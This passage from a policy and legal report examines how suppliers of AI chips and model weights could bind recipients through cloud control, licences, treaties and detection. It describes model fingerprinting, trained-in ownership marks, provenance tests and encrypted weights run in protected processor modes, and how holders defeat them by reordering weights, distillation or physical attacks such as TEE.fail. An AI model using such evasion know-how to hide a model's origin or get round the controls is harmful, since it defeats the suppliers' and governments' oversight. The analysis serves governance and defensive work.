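| Supplier-owned data centre in the recipient's country | Shut it down remotely, if the host has not yet taken control | Downloaded files, and the chips if the host seizes them | The supplier, if it copied them abroad |
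| Locally owned data centre that the supplier runs under contract | Withdraw staff, software and support | The chips and everything stored on them | Probably the local owner |

The supplier's control is most secure when the servers are in its own country, because the recipient cannot seize them and a court there can order the provider to preserve its records.

If the supplier owns a data centre abroad, the host government can seize it, as it can seize leased chips. The supplier can still protect the models and data stored there by encrypting them and keeping the keys at home. If it withdraws the keys in time, the host gets working chips but cannot read the files. WilmerHale point out that the November rule has no exception for data centres run by companies headquartered in the United States.

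In a locally owned data centre, the supplier's control depends on its staff and software. When the contract ends, the owner can hire other engineers and install different software, and the arrangement becomes much like an ordinary sale of chips. The United States can then do little about the existing machines. For example, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, according to Lau and colleagues. The listing restricts new supplies but does not switch off the chips Megaspeed already has.

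### Two disputes with military customers

#### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then began a second review. It said it did not read the customer's content and relied on its own financial records, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but continued its other work for Israel.

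Microsoft's business records gave it enough evidence to act, but it needed journalists with inside sources to tell it what to look for. Its power to end the service also gave it little control over the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved them, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so the data was probably already elsewhere when Microsoft acted several weeks later.

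#### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

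Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case.

The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied in court that it could not do so on the department's classified systems and could not see what military users typed there. If that is right, a company can supply its model as a service and still lack the main advantages of cloud access, which are seeing how the model is used and being able to change it or shut it off. When the customer's side controls the machines, the company can refuse to provide new versions, but it has to rely on the customer to obey the limits on the current one.

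The dispute also shows how a powerful customer can retaliate. The six-month phase-out suggests that the department could not easily replace Claude right away, so Anthropic had some leverage. But OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order, and the government could threaten far more of Anthropic's business than one contract.

### The customers' reply

Governments and companies that depend on foreign cloud providers argue that they have reason to build their own systems because their access can be cut off. They may lose it even if they have broken no promise. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

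The argument is convincing for email and office software, which a customer can replace at a reasonable cost. It is weaker for large-scale AI training, because few countries can make or buy enough advanced chips to do without foreign providers. Even so, a customer that expects to lose access can use the remaining time to train and download models and to teach its staff. The threat of a cut-off may therefore encourage the customer to take what the provider cannot recover.

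A provider could reassure customers by promising to end access only on listed grounds and after notice. Notice of 90 days would give a hospital time to move its patient records, but it would also give a hostile customer time to copy every model it had trained. A reasonable compromise would be to give notice before ending access to ordinary data, but suspend large training runs and weight downloads immediately.

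### Keeping the model where it was trained

A supplier could go further and forbid customers to download the weights of the models they train. Customers would train and run their models in the supplier's facility, and their users would receive only the answers. A condition on the trained model would then be as easy to enforce as one on the chips, because the supplier could end access to both.

American rules do not generally require this. But BIS reviews licences case by case for data centres that serve restricted companies, so it could presumably make this a condition of a licence.

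To enforce the ban, the provider would have to control what data leaves the building. Limiting the total volume would not be enough for a popular service. If a million users each received 100 kilobytes of answers a day, the limit would have to allow at least 100 gigabytes a day, which is enough to copy out a two-terabyte model in 20 days. The provider would also need to check that the outgoing data were answers, or make sure the customer's staff never had access to the unencrypted weights. Neither method would prevent the customer from using the answers to distil another model elsewhere.

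Customers would reasonably fear that the provider might copy a valuable model, raise its prices or withhold the model as leverage in a political dispute. Encryption could reduce the risk of copying if the chips could run the model only with two keys, one held by the customer and one by the provider. After the relationship ended, neither side could use the model alone. The customer would lose an asset it had paid to create, so it would probably demand a lower price, or compensation if the provider ended access without good cause.

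The arrangement would suit a customer that wants to offer an AI service but has no chips of its own. A government that wants a model for its armed forces would be much less likely to accept it, because the model would remain under a foreign supplier's control during a war.

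## Whether use conditions can legally bind model weights

If a customer will not leave its model in a foreign facility, the supplier has to hand over the weights and rely on legal conditions to limit how the customer uses them. Developers already attach such conditions to models they publish. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1 per cent of those licences restricted what people could do with the model. Courts have had little chance to rule on such restrictions. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) wrote that they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce one.

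### Whether weights have an author

Copyright would be the supplier's best tool for enforcing use conditions, because it applies even to people who never agreed to them. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright, so the supplier could sue later holders who copy the weights as well as the first. But the supplier would have to show that copyright protects the weights.

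Henderson and Lemley think a developer would probably fail to establish copyright in model weights in the United States, where copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material a machine produces without a person's creative input. It compared a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. That guidance covers model output, but Henderson and Lemley extend its reasoning to the weights. Developers choose the training data and methods, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns a question into an answer.

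Courts protect compiled software, which also consists of numbers that few people can read, and a developer could argue that they should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that a programmer wrote the source code behind the compiled version, whereas nobody wrote a text that training merely translated into weights. Their answer is persuasive for a large model trained on much of the internet, but less so for a small model trained on examples that the developer's staff wrote and selected. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes copyright in weights as unlikely but reports no settled precedent.

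Copyright probably does protect the program that comes with the weights, but this gives the developer little control because a user can run the same weights with other software.

Sousa e Silva (2024) asks in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* whether Europe's separate right in databases might apply to weights. This right protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, and doesn't require creativity. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating data does not count, and training creates the weights. The right is also generally limited to makers based in the EU, so most American and Chinese developers could not claim it.

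### Two rulings on what weights contain

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich considered whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works. Neither court decided whether the developer owns copyright in the weights.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and also dropped its claims about the model's outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge held that it was not, because the weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's pictures. In December a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning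 of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025).

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that a model reproduces song lyrics, in the legal sense, when it memorises them (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells. The ruling was open to appeal. The results differ partly because the Munich court found that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics, whereas the London judge found no stored pictures.

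If the Munich court's reasoning stands, a songwriter might be able to sue anyone in Germany who stores weights that contain a memorised song. The songwriter would then have a right against later holders that the developer may lack. The songwriter could use it to make a holder pay or delete the model, but it would not help a supplier government enforce a ban on military use. In Britain, a successful appeal by Getty might affect only models that people download. The weights behind the web version of Stable Diffusion stay on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

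### What a contract can do

A contract can restrict the use of something that nobody owns if the user agreed to the contract. Meta requires anyone who downloads a Llama model from its official source to accept the terms first. But other people upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the terms altered or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses and used a permissive licence instead. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same shift towards permissive licences when developers built new models from existing ones. Someone several steps from the original developer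 may therefore see a licence with no limits on use. The original developer might have a claim against whoever removed the limits, but probably not against the person who relied on the new licence.

#### Conditions and mere promises

If a court did recognise copyright in weights, the developer would still have to show that the user had broken a condition of the licence to prove infringement. A user who breaks a condition loses permission to copy the work and so infringes the copyright, whereas breaking a mere promise is only a breach of contract.

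In the American case *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), the licence for free model-railway software required anyone who distributed a modified version to credit the authors and describe the changes. The appeals court treated these terms as conditions, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. In *MDY v Blizzard* (2010), players of the online game World of Warcraft had broken its terms by using a program that played for them. A different appeals court held that the ban on such programs was only a promise, because breaking it did not involve copying, distributing or any other act that copyright reserves to the owner.

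A ban on military use resembles Blizzard's ban on automated play. A duty to include the licence when passing on a model is closer to Jacobsen's terms, because it concerns distribution. Copyright in weights might therefore help a developer keep its notices attached to the file, but not help it control what later holders do with the model.

#### When copyright law overrides a contract

State law governs American contracts, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Appeals courts disagree about which claims it overrides. In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), one court enforced a contract that limited commercial use of a telephone database, reasoning that a contract claim, unlike a copyright claim, requires an agreement. In *Genius v Google* (2022), another court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach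 of its terms. The website did not own the lyrics and was using a contract to seek a copyright owner's control over them.

According to Henderson and Lemley, bans on training a competing model are the most vulnerable to this objection because they restrict the use of uncopyrightable material to protect the developer's market. Bans on impersonation or malicious code are more likely to survive it, since they are meant to prevent harm to other people. A ban on military use arguably belongs with these. Even if a ban survives, a developer that gave the model away would have trouble proving a financial loss, so it would probably have to ask for a court order to stop the use.

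### Whether the restrictions are worth having

Henderson and Lemley conclude that use restrictions on AI are largely unenforceable and that legislatures should prohibit harmful uses directly. They also warn that the restrictions can deter honest researchers from testing a model's safety while doing little to stop criminals.

McDuff and colleagues defend the licences but accept that developers have few ways to find out whether users comply. They want better tools for this and fear that the licences will lose credibility without them. Their best evidence is that people created more than 300 customised licences with their online generator in 14 months. This shows that developers want to set limits, but it doesn't show whether users comply with them.

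A company with lawyers and a reputation may follow a term that might not be enforceable to avoid a lawsuit, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. Use restrictions are therefore most likely to work on established businesses. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that AI companies already use contracts to obtain control that copyright law was designed not to give them. But its examples are mostly hosted services, where the company can also cut off access.

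A legislature can also back a licence term with a statutory duty. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make their licensees preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on copyright in the weights. This duty is of little use against a company with no connection to California.

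### Toner cartridges and soybeans

Patents also bind people who never signed a contract, but a patent owner gives up its patent rights in an item by selling it. Lexmark sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who promised to use them once and return them. Impression Products bought used cartridges, refilled them and resold them. In 2017 the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's sale had ended its patent rights in those cartridges, whatever the customers had promised. Lexmark could still sue its customers for breaking their contracts. By the same rule, Nvidia could not use its American patents to stop a later owner from reselling a chip that Nvidia had sold.

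The first-sale rule lets buyers resell the particular copy they bought, but it does not apply neatly to files, because sending someone a file normally creates another copy. An American appeals court relied on this difference in 2018, when it ruled against ReDigi, a marketplace for used music files. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice allowed people to resell downloaded software, but only if they made their own copy unusable. Neither approach would let a buyer keep a copyrighted model and also distribute copies of it.

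The soybean case *Bowman v Monsanto* (2013) is a closer comparison. Monsanto let farmers sell their harvest as grain but not save it for replanting. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought beans from a grain elevator, planted them and sprayed them with weedkiller. The plants that survived had Monsanto's patented resistance, and he saved their seed. He had made no promise to Monsanto about the beans from the elevator. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, because buying a bean did not give him the right to make new ones.

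*Bowman* shows that a condition on a product that copies itself can bind people who never agreed to it. But Monsanto had a patent on the resistance in every new bean. A developer may have patents on particular methods of training or running a model, but is unlikely to have one on the weights themselves. Without a patent or copyright, the developer of a downloaded model would have only contracts to rely on, and Monsanto's contracts did not bind Bowman when he bought beans from a grain elevator.

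### Why secrecy matters

Trade-secret law can apply to later holders of model weights even if the developer has no copyright or patent in them. In the United States, a person who obtains a secret and has reason to know that someone disclosed it in breach of a duty can be liable for using it. A developer that gives weights to one customer in confidence could therefore sue a company that knowingly buys a leaked copy. But the developer must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, and the law permits reverse engineering.

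A developer gives up this protection when it posts the weights for anyone to download. The developer may also lose it after a leak, once enough people have the weights.

Published weights are also outside American export rules, as they were under the 2025 control on weights. That control is gone, but unpublished American weights presumably still fall under the general rules on exports to embargoed countries and listed companies.

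A recipient of secret weights could therefore weaken both kinds of protection by publishing the weights. The recipient would be in breach, and the supplier might punish it, but everyone else could then use the model more freely. A holder of supplied plutonium has no comparable way to release other holders from their duties.

### What three licences require

Meta's Llama 4 licence, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence used for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the general software licence Apache 2.0 treat use conditions differently. OpenRAIL-M is one of the Responsible AI Licenses, which let people share a model freely but prohibit listed uses.

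| | Llama 4 | OpenRAIL-M | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Meta's acceptable use policy | A list of harmful uses | None |
| Passing the model on | Include the agreement | Impose the same use limits on the next user | Include the licence and notices |
| New model trained on its outputs | Its name must begin with "Llama" if distributed | Counts as a derivative if meant to perform similarly | No rule |
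| Breach of the terms | Meta may terminate, and the user must delete the model | No general termination clause | No general termination clause |

The Llama licence's survival clause keeps Meta's disclaimer of warranties, the limit on its liability and the choice of California law in force after termination, but it does not list the use restrictions. Meta relies instead on the user's duty to delete the model and stop using it, which would prevent every use if the user obeyed. The survival clause does not list that duty either, although the duty only makes sense if it applies after termination.

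OpenRAIL-M's terms are meant to bind later holders more fully than Llama 4's. Anyone who passes the model on must include the restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the recipient, and the licence explicitly counts distilled models as derivatives. This chain of agreements works only while everyone in it cooperates. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer cannot remotely control a file on someone else's computer.

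According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Apache 2.0 does not allow later use limits, because it grants broad rights without conditions on use and lists everything a person must do when redistributing the material. Developers can change their licence terms between models. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V2 and V3 models but released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

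### Chinese military researchers and Llama

In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the People's Liberation Army, published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built from one of Meta's Llama models. They suggested that it could eventually help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* notes that Llama's acceptable use policy prohibits military uses. After Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta said the use was unauthorised. But Meta had limited ways to enforce the policy because its models were public, according to the Reuters story carried by Daily Maverick (2024).

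Reports differ on which early Llama model the researchers used, and this affects the contract claim. Meta originally gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, but copies soon leaked online. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting them, then gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. A researcher who used a leaked copy might never have accepted Meta's terms. Llama 2 was available to the public from the start, but anyone who downloaded it from Meta had to accept a licence.

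If one of the researchers did accept the licence, Meta could terminate it, demand that the researcher delete the model, and sue for breach of contract in California. A military institute might claim immunity as part of the Chinese state, and Meta would need a Chinese court's help to enforce a judgment against researchers with no assets abroad. A copyright claim would require Meta to own copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. Neither trade-secret law nor export controls would help with a model that Meta had published.

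Meta is not known to have sued, so no court tested the licence. Meta also had little reason to sue. The Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that the company told Reuters the role of a single outdated model was "irrelevant" given how much China was investing in AI. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American national-security agencies and their contractors. Meta could therefore waive its ban on military use, and a government that wanted such a ban to last could not rely on Meta to keep it.

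### Promises between governments

A government can promise another government that it will restrict a model, whether or not anyone owns copyright in the model. North Korea's promise about the Yongbyon reactor did not depend on who owned the plutonium. A treaty could define the supplied model, list the forbidden uses and state that the duties continue after a party exits.

To bind its companies and citizens, the recipient state would have to pass a law that applied to anyone in its territory who held a copy, including later holders who had never seen a licence. The treaty would have to require the government to keep that law in force after exit, because the government could otherwise repeal it. A government elsewhere that received a copy would owe the supplier nothing unless it made its own promise.

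#### Immunity

A supplier that wants to enforce the promise in a national court has to overcome state immunity. Courts generally refuse to judge another state's sovereign acts, and a decision to give a model to the armed forces would probably count as one. But many countries, including the United States, allow lawsuits over a foreign state's commercial dealings, such as a contract for software. A state can also waive its immunity in advance. The waiver should cover both the lawsuit and any later seizure of property, because consent to being sued does not normally imply consent to seizure. Military property and central-bank reserves have particularly strong protection from seizure.

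#### A forum that survives exit

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. States can consent in advance through a treaty, but a state that leaves the treaty may withdraw its consent by doing so. In November 2012, Colombia gave a year's notice that it would leave the Pact of Bogotá, a treaty among states in the Americas that gives the court jurisdiction. Nicaragua filed a case on 26 November 2013, the day before the exit took effect, and the court accepted it. A supplier might not discover a breach in time to do the same, so the consent needs to outlast a state's exit from the treaty.

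Governments sometimes agree to investment treaty obligations that outlast their membership. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, and foreign investors can take the state to arbitration during that time. Italy left at the start of 2016, and the oil company Rockhopper brought a claim against it the following year. An AI agreement could preserve arbitration over supplied models in the same way.

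#### A useful remedy

Even a supplier that won its case would have trouble getting a useful remedy. A tribunal could order the recipient state to return or delete the weights, but the supplier could not be sure that no copy remained. International law also lets an injured state respond to a breach by proportionately suspending some of its own duties. The supplier could therefore withhold chips or cloud access it had promised under the agreement, but this would put little pressure on a recipient that no longer wanted either.

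### A transfer followed by exit

Suppose two governments sign an AI agreement in 2027. A developer in the supplier's country then gives the recipient's health ministry the unpublished weights of a large model for use in hospitals. The recipient government promises to prevent military use, to seek consent before any transfer and to bind everyone in its territory by law. These duties and the right to arbitration continue after a government leaves the agreement. The ministry also signs a licence with the developer.

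In 2028 the ministry passes a copy, with consent, to a hospital software company that signs the same licence. The company fine-tunes the model. One of its employees secretly gives the new version to a start-up, which sells a copy to a company in a third country. In 2030 the recipient government leaves the agreement, repeals its law on supplied models and gives the ministry's copy to its armed forces.

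| Holder | What still binds it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient government | The surviving treaty duties | The supplier government, in arbitration |
| Health ministry | The licence, if its terms survive | The developer, if the ministry waived immunity |
| Software company | The licence | The developer, in court or arbitration |
| Start-up | Trade-secret law, if it had reason to know of the leak | The developer, in the recipient's courts |
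| Company in the third country | That country's trade-secret law, on similar terms | The developer, in that country's courts |

The supplier's strongest claim is under the treaty, and the repeal is the easiest breach to prove because the government has to publish it. The supplier can start the arbitration without finding out how the armed forces are using the model. Its claims against the start-up and the foreign company are much weaker, because neither signed a licence and each could say it thought the model was legitimate.

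The agreement could make compensation easier to collect by requiring the recipient to deposit money with a bank in a neutral country before receiving the weights. The bank would return the money in stages, or pay it to the supplier if the arbitrators found a breach. A deposit large enough to deter a government from using a powerful military model might be more than the government would agree to pay, but a smaller one could still discourage carelessness.

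The parties would also have to decide when the duties end. Tying them to the life of the supplied item would not work well, because the file does not wear out and nobody can show that every copy is gone. The duties could end when another developer publishes a model that is at least as capable, since restricting the old one would then achieve little. Publication of the supplied model or any version of it should not count, because the recipient could otherwise end its duties by leaking the file.

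## Detecting breaches of conditions on model weights

An inventory cannot reveal copying, so the supplier in the health ministry example has to recognise its model when it turns up elsewhere, or control the machines that can run it. How well it can recognise the model depends mostly on whether it can get the suspected copy's weights or only its answers.

### Comparing two sets of weights

The most reliable tests need both models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that relies on the random numbers that training starts from. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. Models trained separately will have similar units in different positions, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model's units without moving them. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks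 whether the two are in the same position. The result is a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this closely.

Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs. It worked even on Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through training on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derived from Llama 2. Mistral's chief executive had said that an employee of an early customer leaked it, much as the software company's employee did in the example.

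A holder can defeat this test by reordering the units, which does not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that realigns the units first. It identified every related pair they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but it has no mathematical guarantee against false positives. Both tests classify a distilled model as independent because it shares no weights with the original.

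Developers also merge models by combining their weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that can often work out which models were combined and in what proportions. For one merge of three models, it recovered the published proportions to within about one percentage point, though it needed a list of possible parents and did not certify the result as a merge. In a separate trial, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated comparisons. The sample is small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3 per cent. The tool found no match for a model made by adding layers to an existing one.

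Even a close match may not settle a dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A pattern in the two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.927, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from its public page, and no neutral party repeated the comparison. An AI agreement could avoid this by naming a neutral laboratory in advance to run the comparison. The supplier would not have to give the laboratory its secret weights, because modelDNA stores only a small sample of each model, about 1.5 megabytes.

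### Marks placed before delivery

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the supplier can look for a mark it trained into the model before delivery. With older marks, the model gives odd, fixed answers to secret questions. Fine-tuning, merging with other models, or new instructions from the service's operator can weaken these marks, according to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026).

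Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, hid a mark in the way a model states its conclusions. They trained models to end their answers to mathematics questions with sentences that follow a private set of patterns, whatever the wording. To check a suspect model, the supplier asks it 100 ordinary mathematics questions and declares a match if more than 22 conclusions fit the patterns.

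The mark remained detectable in all 57 tests on three models with 3 to 7 billion weights, including tests that removed half the weights or translated the answers into another language and back. In further trials on one of these models, the mark survived fine-tuning on each of four datasets. It also survived distillation when only 50 of the 1,000 training questions were about mathematics, but not when none were. The five older marks tested failed in every distillation trial.

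The evidence on false positives is much weaker, since Sun and colleagues checked only three unmarked models at this level. They chose the threshold of 22 to keep false matches below one in a thousand, but that rate depends on other unmarked models behaving like the ones they used to set it. A mark that survives distillation so easily could also incriminate an innocent developer. If another company trains on a marked model's answers that people have posted online, its model might pick up the mark even though the company never had the weights. The supplier would need to compare weights to distinguish this from a case where the company did have them.

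A supplier could give each recipient a differently marked copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to whoever leaked it. In the example, the ministry passed its copy to the software company, so both copies would carry the same mark. The supplier should therefore deliver every authorised copy itself. It should also deposit a sealed description of each mark with a neutral body beforehand, because a recipient could otherwise claim the supplier invented the mark after seeing the suspect model's answers.

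The mark has to stay secret, because a holder who knows it can train the model to stop showing it. *iSeal* (2025) ties the mark to a secret key, partly to prevent this and partly to stop others from guessing the mark and claiming the model as theirs.

### Testing an unmarked model through its answers

A supplier that delivered a model without an identifying mark can still compare the model's outputs with those of a suspect model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect, the possible parent and unrelated models the same random prompts, and count how often the suspect predicts the same next token as each of the others. If it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, they conclude that one derives from the other.

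A trial of the test covered more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the matches it reported were wrong, and it missed 10 to 20 per cent of the real ones. The share of wrong matches could be much higher for a supplier that searched widely. Suppose ten of 1,000 commercial services use the supplier's model and the test wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would then flag about 20 services that don't use the model, along with eight or nine that do.

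Similar answers are also an unreliable sign that one model was built from another. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, behaved less like Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the holder is not trying to hide the model's origin, which is unlikely to be true of a government that has just broken a treaty.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives stronger evidence without a mark. Models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so if a suspect model predicts the developer's later examples better than the earlier ones, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. In trials on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models,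 the p-value was about one in 100 million or smaller in all but six cases. Three of those six escaped detection but had become much worse at predicting text.

This method suits models that a supplier has already delivered, because the only preparation it needs is a record of the training order. The developer has to keep that record for as long as the condition lasts, and has to disclose at least part of it if others are to check the result.

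There is less evidence on detecting distillation without a mark. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 model scored 0.31 on the paper's test before it was trained on a Mistral model's answers and 0.88 afterwards. This result is promising but covers only one pair of models.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model, without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Outsiders found out within hours from Cursor's network traffic rather than from a statistical test. A developer inspecting the traffic saw the model's internal name, which began "kimi-k2p5", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. vc.ru's *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2* reports that Cursor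 had blocked this kind of inspection for the previous version but not yet for the new one.

A researcher at Moonshot then found that Composer 2 divided text into tokens exactly as Kimi K2.5 did. He wrote that Cursor had neither respected the licence nor paid, but his post later disappeared. Moonshot's official account said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks, a company that hosts models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor's co-founder admitted it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi. In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi model.

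Cursor therefore seems to have met its licence terms, though its arrangement with Fireworks is not public. vc.ru says the public licence bars free use by services earning more than $20 million a month, which Cursor far exceeded. The licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 only required such services to display the model's name prominently. If the same requirement applied to Composer 2, Cursor broke it at first, unless its commercial arrangement waived it.

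The researcher was right about the model, but he apparently mistook an approved use for a breach, even though he worked for the supplier. A government supplier could make the same mistake if one ministry investigated a transfer that another had approved, so it needs a central record of its consents to check before it accuses anyone.

### Delivering weights in sealed form

Instead of searching for stray copies, the supplier can try to make them useless. It encrypts the weights and delivers the file without the key. The recipient can then run the model only on processors with a protected mode, which hides data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia has offered such a mode since the H100. Each time the model starts, the machines go through these steps:

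1. The recipient's server loads an agreed program in protected mode.
2. The processor computes a short digital summary of the program and signs it with a key that its manufacturer installed.
3. The supplier's server checks the signature and compares the summary with that of the approved program.
4. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected session can read.
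5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, and only the model's answers come out.

The recipient can still copy the encrypted file, but each copy needs a key to run. If the supplier has approved 40 servers, it can refuse a key to the forty-first. The supplier can therefore count working installations, as it would count chips, and compare the total with the number the recipient declared.

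Someone has to keep issuing keys for as long as the recipient may use the model. The program could delete its key after 30 days, so the model would stop within a month if the supplier refused to issue a new one. A buyer would worry about coercion, as with chips that need renewed permission to run, but refusing a key would disable only one model, and the chips could still run others.

If the agreement lets hospitals go on using the model after the recipient leaves, the supplier should not be the only one able to issue keys. A neutral body could issue them, with instructions to keep doing so unless arbitrators find a breach. That body would need money and staff for years after the two governments had stopped cooperating.

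#### If the holder breaks the seal

Like other tamper-resistant hardware, the protected mode is weakest against an owner with physical access and time. In October 2025 researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract secret keys from the protected modes of current Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could also use the stolen keys to undermine the remote check on Nvidia's chips. The manufacturers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks.

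One successful attack gives the holder an unencrypted copy of the model, which the supplier cannot disable by refusing further keys. The supplier might not notice, because the holder could keep requesting keys for its approved servers while running the stolen copy elsewhere. The supplier should therefore mark the weights before encrypting them, so that it can recognise a copy that reaches the public. Sealing protects better against the dishonest employee in the example, who could carry away the encrypted file but probably not take apart a guarded server.

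### Which breaches a supplier could notice

The tests described here can show where a model came from, but not what its holder did with it. In the example, the armed forces might run their copy on a closed network, where the supplier cannot obtain the model's weights or its answers. A sealed model would not solve this either, because the remote check confirms only which program is running. An approved hospital program might answer an army planner's questions as well as an army doctor's.

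The supplier might obtain documents that the armed forces wrote with the model and try to identify the model from the text alone. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested two methods for doing this. One looks for phrases from the developer's training data. On text from a model with 6.9 billion weights, the typical result became statistically significant only at about 1.3 million tokens, far more than a few leaked reports would contain. The other method needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order. In small-scale trials, this method stopped working after moderate fine-tuning. Even a positive result would show only that the model wrote the text, so the supplier would have to prove separately that the text came from the armed forces.

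| Condition | Could the supplier notice a breach? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do not publish the weights | Usually | A comparison of the published weights |
| Keep the licence and notices on distributed versions | Usually | The published files |
| Do not sell access without consent | Often, if the service is open to the public | A mark or the training order |
| Do not distil the model | Sometimes, if the new model is public | A mark that survives distillation |
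| Do not pass the weights on privately | Rarely | An informant, or a later leak |
| Do not use the model for military purposes | Rarely | An informant or captured equipment |
| Delete the model when the licence ends | Only if a copy reappears | A comparison with that copy |

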